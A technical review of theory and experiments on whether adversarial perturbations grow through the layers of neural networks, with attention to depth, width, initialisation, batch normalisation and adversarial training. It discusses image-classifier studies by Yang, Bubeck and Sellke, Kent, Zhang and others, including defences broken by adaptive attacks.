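Batch normalisation takes each unit's weighted sums over a batch of inputs that the network processes together, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, analysed very wide, fully connected networks that use it at every layer and have no residual connections. They proved that at initialisation the gradients grow exponentially with depth for essentially all commonly used nonlinear functions. Changing the variance of the weights cannot prevent this, because the normalisation cancels any change of scale.

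In ReLU networks with batch normalisation and large batches, the squared gradient grows by a factor of $\pi/(\pi - 1)$, about 1.47, per layer. A ReLU halves the squared size of a tiny perturbation, on average. It reduces the variance across unrelated inputs further, to about 0.34 of its previous value, because its outputs are never negative and so share a positive mean. Batch normalisation subtracts this mean and rescales the variance to 1. This rescaling also enlarges the perturbation, so its squared size grows by a factor of 0.5/0.34, or about 1.47.

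A typical tiny perturbation thus becomes about 6.8 times as large over ten layers and about 14,500 times as large over fifty. The spread between inputs stays fixed, so this growth does not come from an overall change of scale. This result is the strongest theoretical support for the claim that small perturbations grow through the layers.

The theorem that Yang and colleagues proved applies only to untrained networks. They found that after a single training step, the gradients at different layers became much more similar in size, provided the gradients had not been too large to begin with. They also found that plain networks with batch normalisation could not be trained at large depths, and their theorem does not cover the residual connections that make very deep networks trainable. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, a 2023 paper, has since presented batch normalisation without gradient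 explosion.

### Input dimension instead of depth

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that depth has no effect on the typical gradient of a large class of ReLU networks at He initialisation. The L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) instead grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. An attacker who can change each input value by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times this norm, so these networks are more vulnerable when their input images are larger.

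In their proof, the derivative of a score with respect to an input value is a sum over all paths through the network from that value to the score. Each path whose units are all active contributes the product of its weights. The weights are independent with mean 0, so when the derivative is squared, the products of different paths average to zero and only the squares of individual paths remain. Under He initialisation, a weight into a ReLU unit with $k$ inputs has variance $2/k$, and the unit is active with probability 1/2, so each such unit on a path multiplies the path's expected square by $1/k$.

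That is also the chance of choosing a particular connection at random while walking backwards from the score to the input. The walk always ends at one of the input values, so the average squared derivatives add up to 1 (apart from a constant factor for the last layer), regardless of the number and width of the layers. If all $d$ input values are connected in the same way, each has an average squared derivative of $1/d$ and a typical derivative of size $1/\sqrt{d}$. Adding $d$ of these sizes gives an L1 norm of about $\sqrt{d}$.

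This corrects Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate for a single linear unit, in which the attacker's effect grew in proportion to the number of inputs. They held the average weight fixed, but standard initialisation makes the weights smaller as the number of inputs rises. Going from an MNIST digit to a colour photograph with 150,000 values therefore increases the effect about 14-fold, not 190-fold.

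The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional layers but not residual connections. It also assumes untrained weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested its prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which added no new information. They then trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size, but the L1 norm of the gradient grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and so did vulnerability to PGD. Adversarial training weakened the effect and, when strong enough, removed it, but it also lowered accuracy somewhat.

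This experiment supports the dependence on input size in trained networks. It did not vary depth, so it cannot confirm that depth still makes no difference after training. This can't be assumed, because continuing to train the same networks after the training loss had reached its minimum made them much more vulnerable, even though test accuracy improved slightly.

### One gradient step in a random network

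A large gradient shows that the loss can change quickly, but not that the class changes. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) studies the class itself, in random networks with one output whose sign decides between two classes. It proves that, for any given input, a single step along the gradient flips the sign with high probability, and that the length of the step relative to the input is of the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. Ignoring constants, that is 3.6% for an MNIST digit and 0.26% for a colour photograph with 150,000 values.

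To see why, let the input have length $\sqrt{d}$, so that its values are typically of size 1. The output and the L2 norm of its gradient are then both of constant size. If the network were exactly linear, a step of length $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ would bring the output to zero. That length is also constant, so relative to the length of the input it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Most of the proof shows that the gradient barely changes over such a short distance, even though some units switch on or off. Random deep networks are easy to fool because they behave almost like linear functions, which agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain this close to linear.

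The theorem holds for any fixed depth, but it gets weaker as the depth rises. For a network with $\ell$ hidden layers and a failure probability of at most $\delta$, the relative size of the step is at most

$$C^{\ell}\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

where $C$ is a constant that the paper does not specify. If $C$ were 2, nine hidden layers would contribute a factor of 512, and for a colour photograph the guaranteed step could be longer than the image itself. This does not mean that deeper random networks are harder to fool. The factor arises because the proof makes a cautious estimate at every layer, allowing for outputs as large as about $2^\ell$ and gradients as small as about $1/2^{\ell}$. The proof also needs extremely wide layers. The narrowest has to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest, with an exponent of 240 times the number of hidden layers, which no practical network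 comes near.

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a result of this kind needs some limit on depth. Once a random network has at least $d^3$ layers of suitable width, its output is nearly the same for all inputs of equal length, with a probability of at least 0.9. All these inputs then belong to the same class, and no perturbation among them can change it. The cause is that random ReLU layers draw inputs together. If the activations of two inputs are at an angle $\theta$, the cosine of their angle after the next wide layer is on average

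$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\pi} + \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)\cos\theta$$

Two inputs that start at a right angle are about 71° apart after one layer, 29° apart after ten and 9° apart after fifty.

A network that gives every input the same class is robust but useless. For an MNIST digit, $d^3$ is about 480 million layers, so the theorem does not describe real networks. For networks between a fixed depth and $d^3$ layers, the effect of depth on sensitivity is still an open question, even with random weights.

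Inputs move close enough together to matter even at ordinary depths. At He initialisation, a tiny perturbation keeps its average size over fifty layers, while the distance between two unrelated inputs shrinks to about a ninth. The perturbation therefore grows about ninefold relative to the distance between inputs. Training that separates the classes by amplifying the small differences between inputs would probably amplify perturbations too, although it could also learn weights that treat perturbations differently.

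### How initialisation changes the effect of depth

Some theorists have concluded that depth makes networks less robust, others that it can help. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, traced part of the disagreement to initialisation. They measured how much the output changes, to first order, under a random perturbation from an L2 ball of radius $\varepsilon$, averaged over inputs and initial weights. Their main theorem concerns "lazy" training, in which a very wide network learns to fit its data while its weights barely move. For a network with $L$ layers, width $m$, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs at He initialisation, the average change divided by $\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times

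$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

LeCun initialisation multiplies the same expression by $(1/\sqrt{2})^{L-2}$, so the bound decreases exponentially with depth once the network is deep enough, whereas in the other case it increases with depth.

Even at He initialisation, the effect of depth depends on width. For a ten-layer MNIST network with 784 inputs, ten outputs and 1,024 units per layer, the first term, which contains the depth, is about 13 and dominates the second, which is about 0.11. With 16,384 units per layer, the first term is about 0.00001, so a two-layer network would have practically the same bound. Increasing the width first raises the bound and then lowers it.

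The benefit of depth at LeCun initialisation comes largely from scale. The networks in the theorem have no biases, so switching from He to LeCun initialisation lowers the gain and the margin of an untrained network by the same factor.

Zhu and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with two to ten layers on MNIST. As they had predicted, the average change in the output under random perturbations rose with depth under He initialisation and fell under LeCun initialisation. The trained networks may differ in more than scale, but the experiment did not measure how often an attack changed the class, so it does not show which networks an attacker could fool more easily.

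Upper bounds alone cannot settle the effect of depth. Zhu and colleagues restated two earlier upper bounds on the same quantity in terms of their own measure. The bound by Huang and colleagues grows exponentially with depth, while the bound by Wu and colleagues grows only polynomially. For networks whose weights change substantially during training, Zhu and colleagues proved a result only for two-layer networks early in training. Greater width improved average robustness in that setting, but depth was fixed.

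### Adversarial training in mean-field theory

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, considered perturbations chosen by an attacker. They proved that in a wide random network the largest change in the outputs is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\beta\,\omega^{L/2}$$

where $\beta$ depends on the norms and, for most choices of them, on the numbers of inputs and outputs. In a plain ReLU network, $\omega$ equals $v/2$, the same value as $\chi$. At He initialisation it is 1, and the bound does not grow with depth. In their residual networks, $\omega$ is $1 + v/2$. With $v = 2$, fifty layers then multiply the bound by $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. Without biases, however, the clean outputs grow by the same factor, so this growth does not make the network easier to fool.

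Kumano and colleagues then analysed training with a penalty on the largest change in the outputs. The penalty pushes the weights towards zero, which lowers $\omega$. In a plain network that starts with $\omega = 1$, $\omega$ falls below 1 and the gradients begin to vanish exponentially with depth. At $\omega = 0.9$, for example, fifty layers reduce the squared gradient to 0.5% of its size. Deep, narrow plain networks therefore become untrainable under adversarial training, even with careful initialisation. In a residual network, the direct path keeps $\omega$ at 1 or above, so training can continue.

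They also calculated how the network's capacity, measured by a quantity called the Fisher–Rao norm, changes over training time $t$. For depth $L$ and width $N$, it scales as

$$L - \frac{tL^2}{N} = L\left(1 - \frac{tL}{N}\right)$$

A deeper network starts with more capacity but loses a larger share of it as training proceeds. Doubling the width halves the share lost. The theory covers only early training, but in the paper's experiments width still significantly affected robustness after training was complete. Depth here makes the defence harder to train, which is a different problem from making a finished network easier to fool.

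### Theorems in which size helps

The best-known theorem against the size claim does not assume random weights. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit them at all. For $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each and a model with $p$ parameters, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

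$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model can generally fit $n$ examples with about $n$ parameters. To keep its Lipschitz constant from growing with the size of the problem, it needs about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the input dimension.

The law assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the model fits them more closely than the noise level, so it has memorised part of the noise. It also assumes that the model's weights are not extremely large and that small changes to them change the function only slightly. Finally, it assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

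A rough counting argument leads to the same formula. A function with Lipschitz constant $K$, chosen without looking at the data, typically varies by only about $K/\sqrt{d}$ on isoperimetric inputs of length 1, so it is very unlikely to follow the noise in the labels. The chance that it does so on all $n$ examples is roughly $e^{-nd/K^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For at least one of them to fit, $p$ must be at least about $nd/K^2$, and solving for $K$ gives the law.

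MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Leaving out constants, a model with 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 28. The minimum falls to 10 with 470,000 parameters and to 1 with 47 million. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so the minimum would fall to 1 at about 154 million parameters.

The law applies to trained networks that meet its assumptions, and in this form it counts total parameters without distinguishing depth from width. If doubling the number of layers doubles the number of parameters, the minimum Lipschitz constant falls by 29%. The product bound can still rise as layers are added, because it is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and the law gives a lower bound.

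The law is hard to reconcile with the claim that extra parameters in themselves help an attacker, because a model that fits noisy data this closely with too few parameters must be steep somewhere. But the law establishes only that such a model needs many parameters to be smooth. Training a large model may still not produce a smooth one, and the steep places in a small model may not lie near the inputs an attacker would choose. The law does not apply to a small model that leaves the noise unfitted, and such a model may be smooth.

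The number of parameters a model needs also depends heavily on isoperimetry. The relevant $d$ in the formula can be smaller than the number of pixels, as it is for the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, whose copied pixels do not vary independently. At 256 pixels per side, these images have 64 times as many values as the originals, but a network does not need 64 times as many parameters, because it could average the copied pixels and then proceed as before.

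*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that on general data, a number of parameters proportional to $n$, without the extra factor of $d$, may be enough for a smooth fit. According to a summary in *Does Order Matter* (2026), the paper proved that the Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of $n^{1/d}$ for general data of bounded size. For MNIST, which has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.01, while the original law gives 28 for a model with 60,000 parameters. Without an assumption about the data, the theory places almost no limit on how smooth a small model can be.

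More recently, Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to a broad family of losses that includes the common ones for classification. *Does Order Matter* describes their result and itself connects the law to robust generalisation, which means resisting attacks on inputs that were not in the training data. This connection needs its own argument, because a smooth model can fit every training label and still have small margins on new inputs. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the size of the gradient fell on the training images as training continued but rose on the test images, and the gap widened with image size.

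## Measurements of perturbations inside trained networks

Training changes a network's weights and therefore the directions that each layer stretches, so theorems about random weights are not enough to predict how a perturbation behaves in a trained classifier. Anyone with the weights can measure this behavior by recording the activations at every layer. Nearly all the measurements described here come from image classifiers.

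### Comparing a clean input with an attacked one

The experimenter runs a clean input $x$ through the network, stores the activations $z_l(x)$ at each layer, does the same with an attacked copy $x'$, and compares the two sets. The absolute difference, the norm of $z_l(x') - z_l(x)$, depends on the scale of the activations. The relative perturbation divides the scale out:

$$E_l = \frac{\|z_l(x') - z_l(x)\|}{\|z_l(x)\|}$$

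This measure also rises when the clean activations in the denominator shrink, even if the perturbation stays the same size.

Layers also hold different numbers of values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while a classifier with 101 classes produces 101 scores. Some researchers therefore measure the average change per value instead of the perturbation's total length. This makes large and small layers comparable, but it also makes a perturbation appear to grow when a network condenses many values into a few. A perturbation with the same Euclidean length in the photograph and in the 101 scores would appear to grow 39-fold by this measure.

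The natural control is random noise of the same size as the attack. If the noise grows as much as the attack, the network enlarges small changes in general. If only the attack grows, the attacker has found directions that the layers stretch. The sizes have to match because larger perturbations tend to grow by smaller factors than smaller ones.

### The error amplification effect

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, noticed that perturbations grow through the layers while they were trying to clean attacked images. They placed a denoiser in front of Inception v3, a pretrained classifier for ImageNet, which is a large collection of photographs. The denoiser is a second network that estimates the attacker's changes and subtracts them. They trained it to bring each pixel as close as possible to its clean value.

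When the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness steps out of 255, the attacked images differed from the clean ones by 0.0437 on average. The denoiser cut this difference by more than 60%, to 0.0164, but did not improve the classifier's accuracy, which was 14.4% without the denoiser and 13.8% with it.

A cruder denoiser left a difference of 0.0360, more than twice as much, yet raised accuracy to 36.7%. It left the same difference on unattacked images, so most of the difference probably came from the denoiser's own blurring rather than the attack. The size of the pixel difference was therefore a poor predictor of lost accuracy. The blurring also lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%.

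Liao and colleagues plotted the relative perturbation at successive layers of the classifier for attacked images, images with Gaussian noise, and images cleaned by each of two kinds of denoiser. They concluded that the small perturbation left after denoising grew progressively through the network and was large by the top layers, and they named this the "error amplification effect".

They then trained the denoiser so that its output would produce the same activations near the top of the classifier, or the same final scores, as the clean image, rather than match its pixels. The denoiser could leave harmless noise in place and concentrate on the part of the perturbation that the classifier would enlarge. It won a competition on adversarial defences at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

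The denoiser failed when the attack took it into account. Liao and colleagues had computed their attacks without the denoiser, and acknowledged in a footnote that such attacks should be called oblivious. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran PGD on the denoiser and the classifier together. With changes limited to 4 brightness steps, accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack produced whichever wrong class the attacker chose 100% of the time.

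This failure means that Liao and colleagues' denoiser had learned to suppress the perturbations in its training set, but small changes in other directions could still make the combined network give a wrong answer. It does not cast doubt on the growth they observed, but it shows that a low growth curve under a fixed set of perturbations is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knows the defence can look for others that still grow.

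### ReLUs and convolutions in VGG-16

In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how perturbations grow through VGG-16, a plain classifier with 13 convolutional layers and no residual connections, trained on CIFAR-10. Their neuron sensitivity is the average absolute change in one channel's values between a clean image and its attacked copy. Their sensitivity ratio divides this change by the size of the clean values. They recorded the ratio separately after each convolution and after the ReLU that follows it.

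The table shows the ratio in the last four convolutional layers of a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one, under PGD with a budget of 2 brightness steps.

| Layer | Ordinary: convolution | Ordinary: ReLU | Adversarially trained: convolution | Adversarially trained: ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 4.48 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 5.84 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 20.60 | 0.32 | 1.08 |
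| 13 | 1.48 | 11.11 | 0.23 | 1.78 |

The ratio jumps after every ReLU and drops after the next convolution. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ReLU layers amplify the error and that convolutional layers counteract this amplification.

Much of this pattern comes from the measure itself. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it cannot enlarge an absolute difference, but it can enlarge a relative one. Suppose a channel has the clean values −1, −1, −1 and 0.1, and the attack changes them to −1, −1, 0.5 and 0.6. The absolute changes add up to 2.0 and the absolute clean values to 3.1, which gives a ratio of about 0.65. The ReLU turns the clean values into 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 and the attacked ones into 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.6. The total change has halved to 1.0, but the ratio has risen to 10 because the clean values now add up to only 0.1. A few channels whose activations are close to zero on the clean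 image can therefore dominate the average.

Comparing one convolution with the next avoids this problem. From layer 10 to layer 13, the ratio roughly doubles from 0.72 to 1.48, an increase of about 27% per layer. Over these layers, it grows 2.3-fold at a budget of 1 brightness step but 1.6-fold at a budget of 8. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slower growth of larger perturbations to denoising by the intermediate layers. A ceiling on the ratio would also slow their growth. If an attack leaves the total size of the activations unchanged, the ratio cannot exceed 2, and at a budget of 8 it reached 1.88 after the last convolution.

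Adversarial training raised robust accuracy at a budget of 2 from 20.6% to 72.2%. The relative perturbation still nearly doubled between layers 10 and 13 of the adversarially trained network, from 0.12 to 0.23. But at layer 10 it was already only a sixth of that in the ordinary network, so the advantage arose earlier in the network.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio for images with Gaussian noise. In the ordinary network it peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly, and then rose through the remaining layers, so the later layers also amplified the noise that was left. Under attack, the ratio rose layer by layer from the start. The noisy images came from a standard set of corrupted images, and the noise did not match the attack in size, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not their heights.

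### Growth and depth in Kent's experiments

Unlike these two studies, Kent compared networks of different depths, with ResNets and with plain convolutional networks that he built to vary depth and channels separately. He trained them on Food-101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes. His attack takes five gradient steps to push the scores as far as possible from their clean values, and returns the perturbation to a fixed size after each step. He measured size as the root-mean-square change per value.

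In one example with 32 images and an 18-layer ResNet, the difference between the clean and attacked activations grew about 747-fold from input to output. Spread evenly over the 18 layers, this is a factor of 1.44 per layer, although Kent recorded the activations at only seven points. Part of the growth arises because the difference is averaged over fewer values in later layers. The Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is not averaged, grew about 19-fold, or 1.18-fold per layer, if the images had the usual ResNet size of 224 by 224 pixels. This correction is the same for all networks with the same inputs and classes, so it does not affect comparisons between networks of different depths.

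Kent defines the susceptibility ratio as the factor by which a perturbation grows from input to output, averaged over many images and attack sizes with a geometric mean. For a given network, the ratio stayed fairly stable when he varied the attack size by three orders of magnitude, as the first-order rule for small perturbations implies.

Depth hardly changed the ratio in the trained ResNets. It was 781 with 18 layers, 791 with 34, 854 with 50, 893 with 101 and 847 with 152. The 152-layer network has more than eight times as many layers as the 18-layer one, but its ratio was only about 8% higher. If the 18-layer network's average growth factor of 1.44 per layer had applied throughout the 152-layer network, the ratio would have been about $2 \times 10^{24}$.

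The plain networks behaved differently. They use batch normalisation and have no residual connections.

| Layers | Untrained, 32 channels | Trained, 32 channels | Trained, 256 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 | 577 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1,470 | 1,696 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 2,144 | 2,371 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 2,361 | 2,846 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 | 3,257 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 | 2,472 |

Before training, growth is close to exponential between 8 and 32 layers. With 256 channels, the ratio in untrained networks rose from 1.28 to 92 over those 24 layers, a factor of about 1.20 per layer. Yang and colleagues' theorem on batch normalisation gives 1.21 per layer for wide, fully connected ReLU networks. Kent's untrained networks fit this theory, though the close agreement may be partly luck because his networks are convolutional and he used attacks.

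After training, the ratio no longer grows exponentially with depth. In the 32-channel networks, going from two layers to four raised the ratio by about 890, and going from four to 32 raised it by about another 1,690. The ratio then fell at 64 layers, as it did for two of the other three channel counts. Kent describes the relationship as closer to logarithmic than exponential. The number of channels had little effect.

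Training mattered far more than depth for the shallow networks. It raised the ratio about 770-fold in the two-layer network and about 29-fold in the 32-layer one. Kent also switched from random inputs to photographs for the trained networks, so training may not account for the whole change. Some of the increase is probably also a change of scale, because training makes the network confident by spreading its scores apart, which enlarges the margin along with the ratio.

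Kent did not divide the output changes by the margins, so his best evidence for the depth claim is the correlation between the susceptibility ratio and accuracy under attack, which was −0.911 at an attack radius of 0.01. He used only photographs that every trained model classified correctly before the attack, so the models did not differ in clean accuracy on these images. In the plain networks, therefore, the margins did not grow enough to make up for the higher ratios. The relationship was weak among the ResNets, whose ratios were all similar.

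The attack limits what these accuracy figures can show, because it takes only five steps and maximises the change in all 101 scores. Some of the perturbation may therefore go into changes that do not lower the margin, such as raising the scores of several wrong classes that were never close to winning. A stronger attack aimed at the margin could lower accuracy in every network, possibly by different amounts. The ratio could also drop at 64 layers because five steps no longer find the worst direction in such a deep plain network.

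Kent concludes from these results that depth adds vulnerability faster than it adds accuracy, but the two increases are not directly comparable. The susceptibility ratio has no upper limit and rose 5.5-fold between 2 and 32 layers, whereas accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a network that starts above about 18% accuracy could not improve 5.5-fold. The results do suggest that adding layers to a shallow plain network makes it less robust on these photographs, but they give little reason to expect the same from a deeper ResNet.

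His theoretical argument for exponential growth is weaker than his measurements. In an appendix he treats a network as a product of $d \times d$ random matrices whose entries have variance 1. Each multiplication then enlarges a vector by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, or $\sqrt{d/2}$ with ReLUs, and $L$ layers enlarge it by

$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{L/2}$$

With 64 units per layer, the formula gives growth by a factor of 5.7 at every layer. At He initialisation the factor would be exactly 1, so the exponential growth comes from the assumed variance. The formula also implies that going from 32 to 256 units should raise the growth per layer by a factor of 2.8, but in Kent's own untrained networks more channels generally lowered the ratio. Kent adds that batch normalisation would divide out the growth in overall scale. He still expects small differences to compound, but gives no formula for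 how fast.

### Growth at a few transitions

An average factor per layer suggests steady growth. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, found something less even. They tested four networks (ResNets with 18 and 34 layers, and VGG networks with 11 and 13) on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. They divided each of these 12 combinations into seven or eight transitions between stages, and at each transition computed how much the squared change per value grew:

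$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + 10^{-4}}, \qquad d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x') - z_k(x)\|_2^2}{D_k}$$

Here $D_k$ is the number of values at stage $k$, and the small constant avoids division by zero. To learn what growth is normal, they cropped images, flipped them and added random noise, then set the limit for each transition at the mean growth under these harmless changes plus three standard deviations. Growth exceeded the limit at one or more transitions for 87.5% of the inputs from four attacks, but for only 3.6% of the harmlessly changed ones. On average, the largest $A_k$ made up 70% of the sum over all transitions, ranging from 51% to 90% among the 12 combinations.

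The 70% figure makes the growth look more concentrated than it is, because it is a share of a sum, while successive factors multiply. Suppose seven transitions each have an $A_k$ of 2 and an eighth has 33. The eighth accounts for 70% of the sum, but it enlarges the perturbation by a factor of only $\sqrt{33}$, or 5.7, while the other seven together enlarge it by $\sqrt{2^7}$, or 11.3.

The location of the jump also varies. In all four CIFAR-10 networks, it came most often between the last internal representation and the scores. On CIFAR-100, and in the ResNets on ImageNet, it came most often at the entry to the last convolutional stage. In the two VGG networks on ImageNet, it came most often in the first stage.

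The change in the number of values may explain the CIFAR-10 result. A standard ResNet-18 reduces 512 values to 10 scores at that point, so a perturbation of unchanged length would have an $A_k$ of about 51. With 100 classes, $A_k$ would be about 5, and the largest jump does occur elsewhere. This effect is the same for the harmless changes, so it does not explain why attacks exceed the limits much more often.

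The size of the perturbations might explain part of that gap. Cropping or flipping a photograph changes most pixels substantially, while an attack changes them by at most a few brightness steps, and a small perturbation can grow by a larger factor. Yun and colleagues included random noise among the harmless changes, but they pooled all three kinds to set the limits.

They built a detector on this idea, which looks for internal layers whose activations do not fit the final ones. It worked well against attackers who did not know about it. Attacks that also targeted the detector fooled the classifier and escaped detection on 77% to 79% of the images, with the detector's threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean images. Ordinary attacks commonly produce the mismatches that the detector looks for, but an attacker can often succeed without them. Yun and colleagues describe the pattern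 as dependent on the setting.

### Random errors at every layer

The widest recent comparison of depths is Tarawneh's *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026), which studies how precisely a computer must store a network's numbers. Rounding introduces a small error at every layer. Tarawneh simulated this by adding Gaussian noise to every weight matrix and to the activations entering it, in proportion to their size. These perturbations are not adversarial, because the input was unchanged and the noise had a random direction. But they show how trained networks of different depths pass on small errors.

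He defined a network's amplification $G$ as the change in its predicted probabilities per unit of relative noise. When the errors at different layers are independent, their squared effects add up:

$$G^2 = q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n$$

Each $q_i$ is the squared effect of noise at one place in the network. If layers neither enlarge nor shrink errors on average, every place contributes a similar amount and $G^2$ grows in proportion to depth. If each layer enlarged errors by 20%, noise in the earliest layers would account for most of $G^2$, and going from 12 to 24 layers would raise $G$ about ninefold.

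Small, plain, fully connected networks came close to the first case. $G^2$ grew roughly linearly with depth, and doubling the number of layers raised $G$ by about 46%. The total error grew because there were more individual errors to add up, with little sign that they compounded from layer to layer.

Even this accumulation was absent in standard convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, where $G$ stayed flat or fell slightly as depth increased. Tarawneh had predicted growth for a plain convolutional network with normalisation after every layer, but training reversed it, although the deepest versions trained poorly. Amplification did rise slightly with depth in some designs, including residual networks with unscaled branches and convolutional networks initialised as the identity function.

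He also measured language models published by other groups. In GPT-2, an early family from OpenAI, amplification fell from 7.3 in the 12-layer model to 3.4 in the 48-layer model, and the deeper model tolerated about twice as much noise before its accuracy halved. The deeper versions are also wider, so depth may not be the reason. Two 24-layer models from another family, Pythia, had amplifications of 29.7 and 7.5, and the model with the lower amplification was twice as wide.

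Amplification was a good predictor of how random noise affected accuracy. In the networks that Tarawneh trained, accuracy fell halfway to chance at a noise level of about $1.45/G$, give or take 14%, and differences in margin did not explain the noise level at which it collapsed. This relationship may not hold for attacks, because the average growth of random noise can stay flat as layers are added while the worst-case growth rises.

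### The role of early layers

Perturbations often grow most sharply late in a network, but retraining experiments trace much of the vulnerability to the first layers. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided ResNets and VGG networks into six modules. They reset some modules of a normally trained network and retrained them on adversarial examples while the rest stayed frozen. They then attacked the resulting network with 200 steps of PGD.

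On CIFAR-10, Siddiqui and Breuel found that retraining only the early modules made the networks much more robust, while retraining only the late modules did not. In the reverse experiment, they retrained the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images, and the robustness disappeared while clean accuracy barely changed. When they tested a ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the first layer contributed most and the benefit levelled off after about seven layers. On ImageNet, where they tested only a ResNet-50, the middle modules also contributed substantially.

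The early layers can make a network vulnerable even when perturbations grow most in the late layers, because the growth factors multiply. If the early layers enlarge a perturbation fourfold and the late layers tenfold, it grows 40-fold in total. Retraining that lowers the early factor to 0.5 reduces the total to fivefold, even though the late layers still show the largest growth. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar pattern in the two VGG-16 networks. Growth in the last layers was similar in both, but the perturbation reaching those layers was much smaller in the robust network.

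By the same arithmetic, lowering the late factor should help just as much, but retraining the late modules did not. Siddiqui and Breuel argue that, for attacked images, the early layers pass on combinations of features that clean images do not produce, and the later layers cannot classify these consistently. In a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, the activations for attacked and clean images already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. This comparison relies on two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data, which can distort distances, although two other mapping methods gave consistent results.

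Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern when they aimed attacks at ten different wrong classes. The most sensitive channels in the early layers were largely the same for all ten targets, but those in the late layers depended on the target. Attacks with different targets therefore seem to exploit the same weaknesses in the early layers and to differ only in the layers that represent particular classes.

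### How far the growth claim holds

There is good evidence that adversarial perturbations to the input grow through the layers of image classifiers with ordinary training. It comes from Inception, VGG and ResNet models on several datasets, and from more than one measure of growth. The size of the growth is less certain, because correcting for the number of values in each layer or for shrinking clean activations can change a figure by a large factor. None of these studies reports growth factors at every layer for both noise and attacks of equal size, so it is also unclear how much of the growth is specific to attacks.

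Exponential growth with depth describes only Kent's untrained plain networks well. In his trained ResNets, total growth was nearly the same at every depth, so the average growth factor per layer fell from 1.45 with 18 layers to 1.05 with 152. The growth claim is sound for ordinary image classifiers, but it supports the depth claim much less than the idea of a small error compounding at every layer suggests.

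## Attacks on ordinarily trained networks of different depths

Experimenters can also test the depth claim without measuring gain or margin. They train networks of different depths on the same data with no defence, attack each under the same limit on perturbation size, and count how many answers change. Published comparisons disagree, partly because the networks differed in more than depth and partly because some of the attacks were weak.

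### Early results on small networks

Szegedy and colleagues measured how much they had to change MNIST images, on average, before a classifier got every training image wrong. The distortion below is the root-mean-square change per pixel. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

| Classifier | Test error | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
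| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.6% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.5% | 0.065 |

The networks with two hidden layers were about as hard to fool as the weakly regularised linear classifier and made less than a quarter as many errors. Weight decay made far more difference to robustness than hidden layers did, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

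The comparison slightly favours the deeper networks, because the search for the smallest perturbation is exact for a linear classifier but only approximate for a network with hidden layers. The true minimum distortions for the networks with hidden layers may therefore be lower than those in the table.

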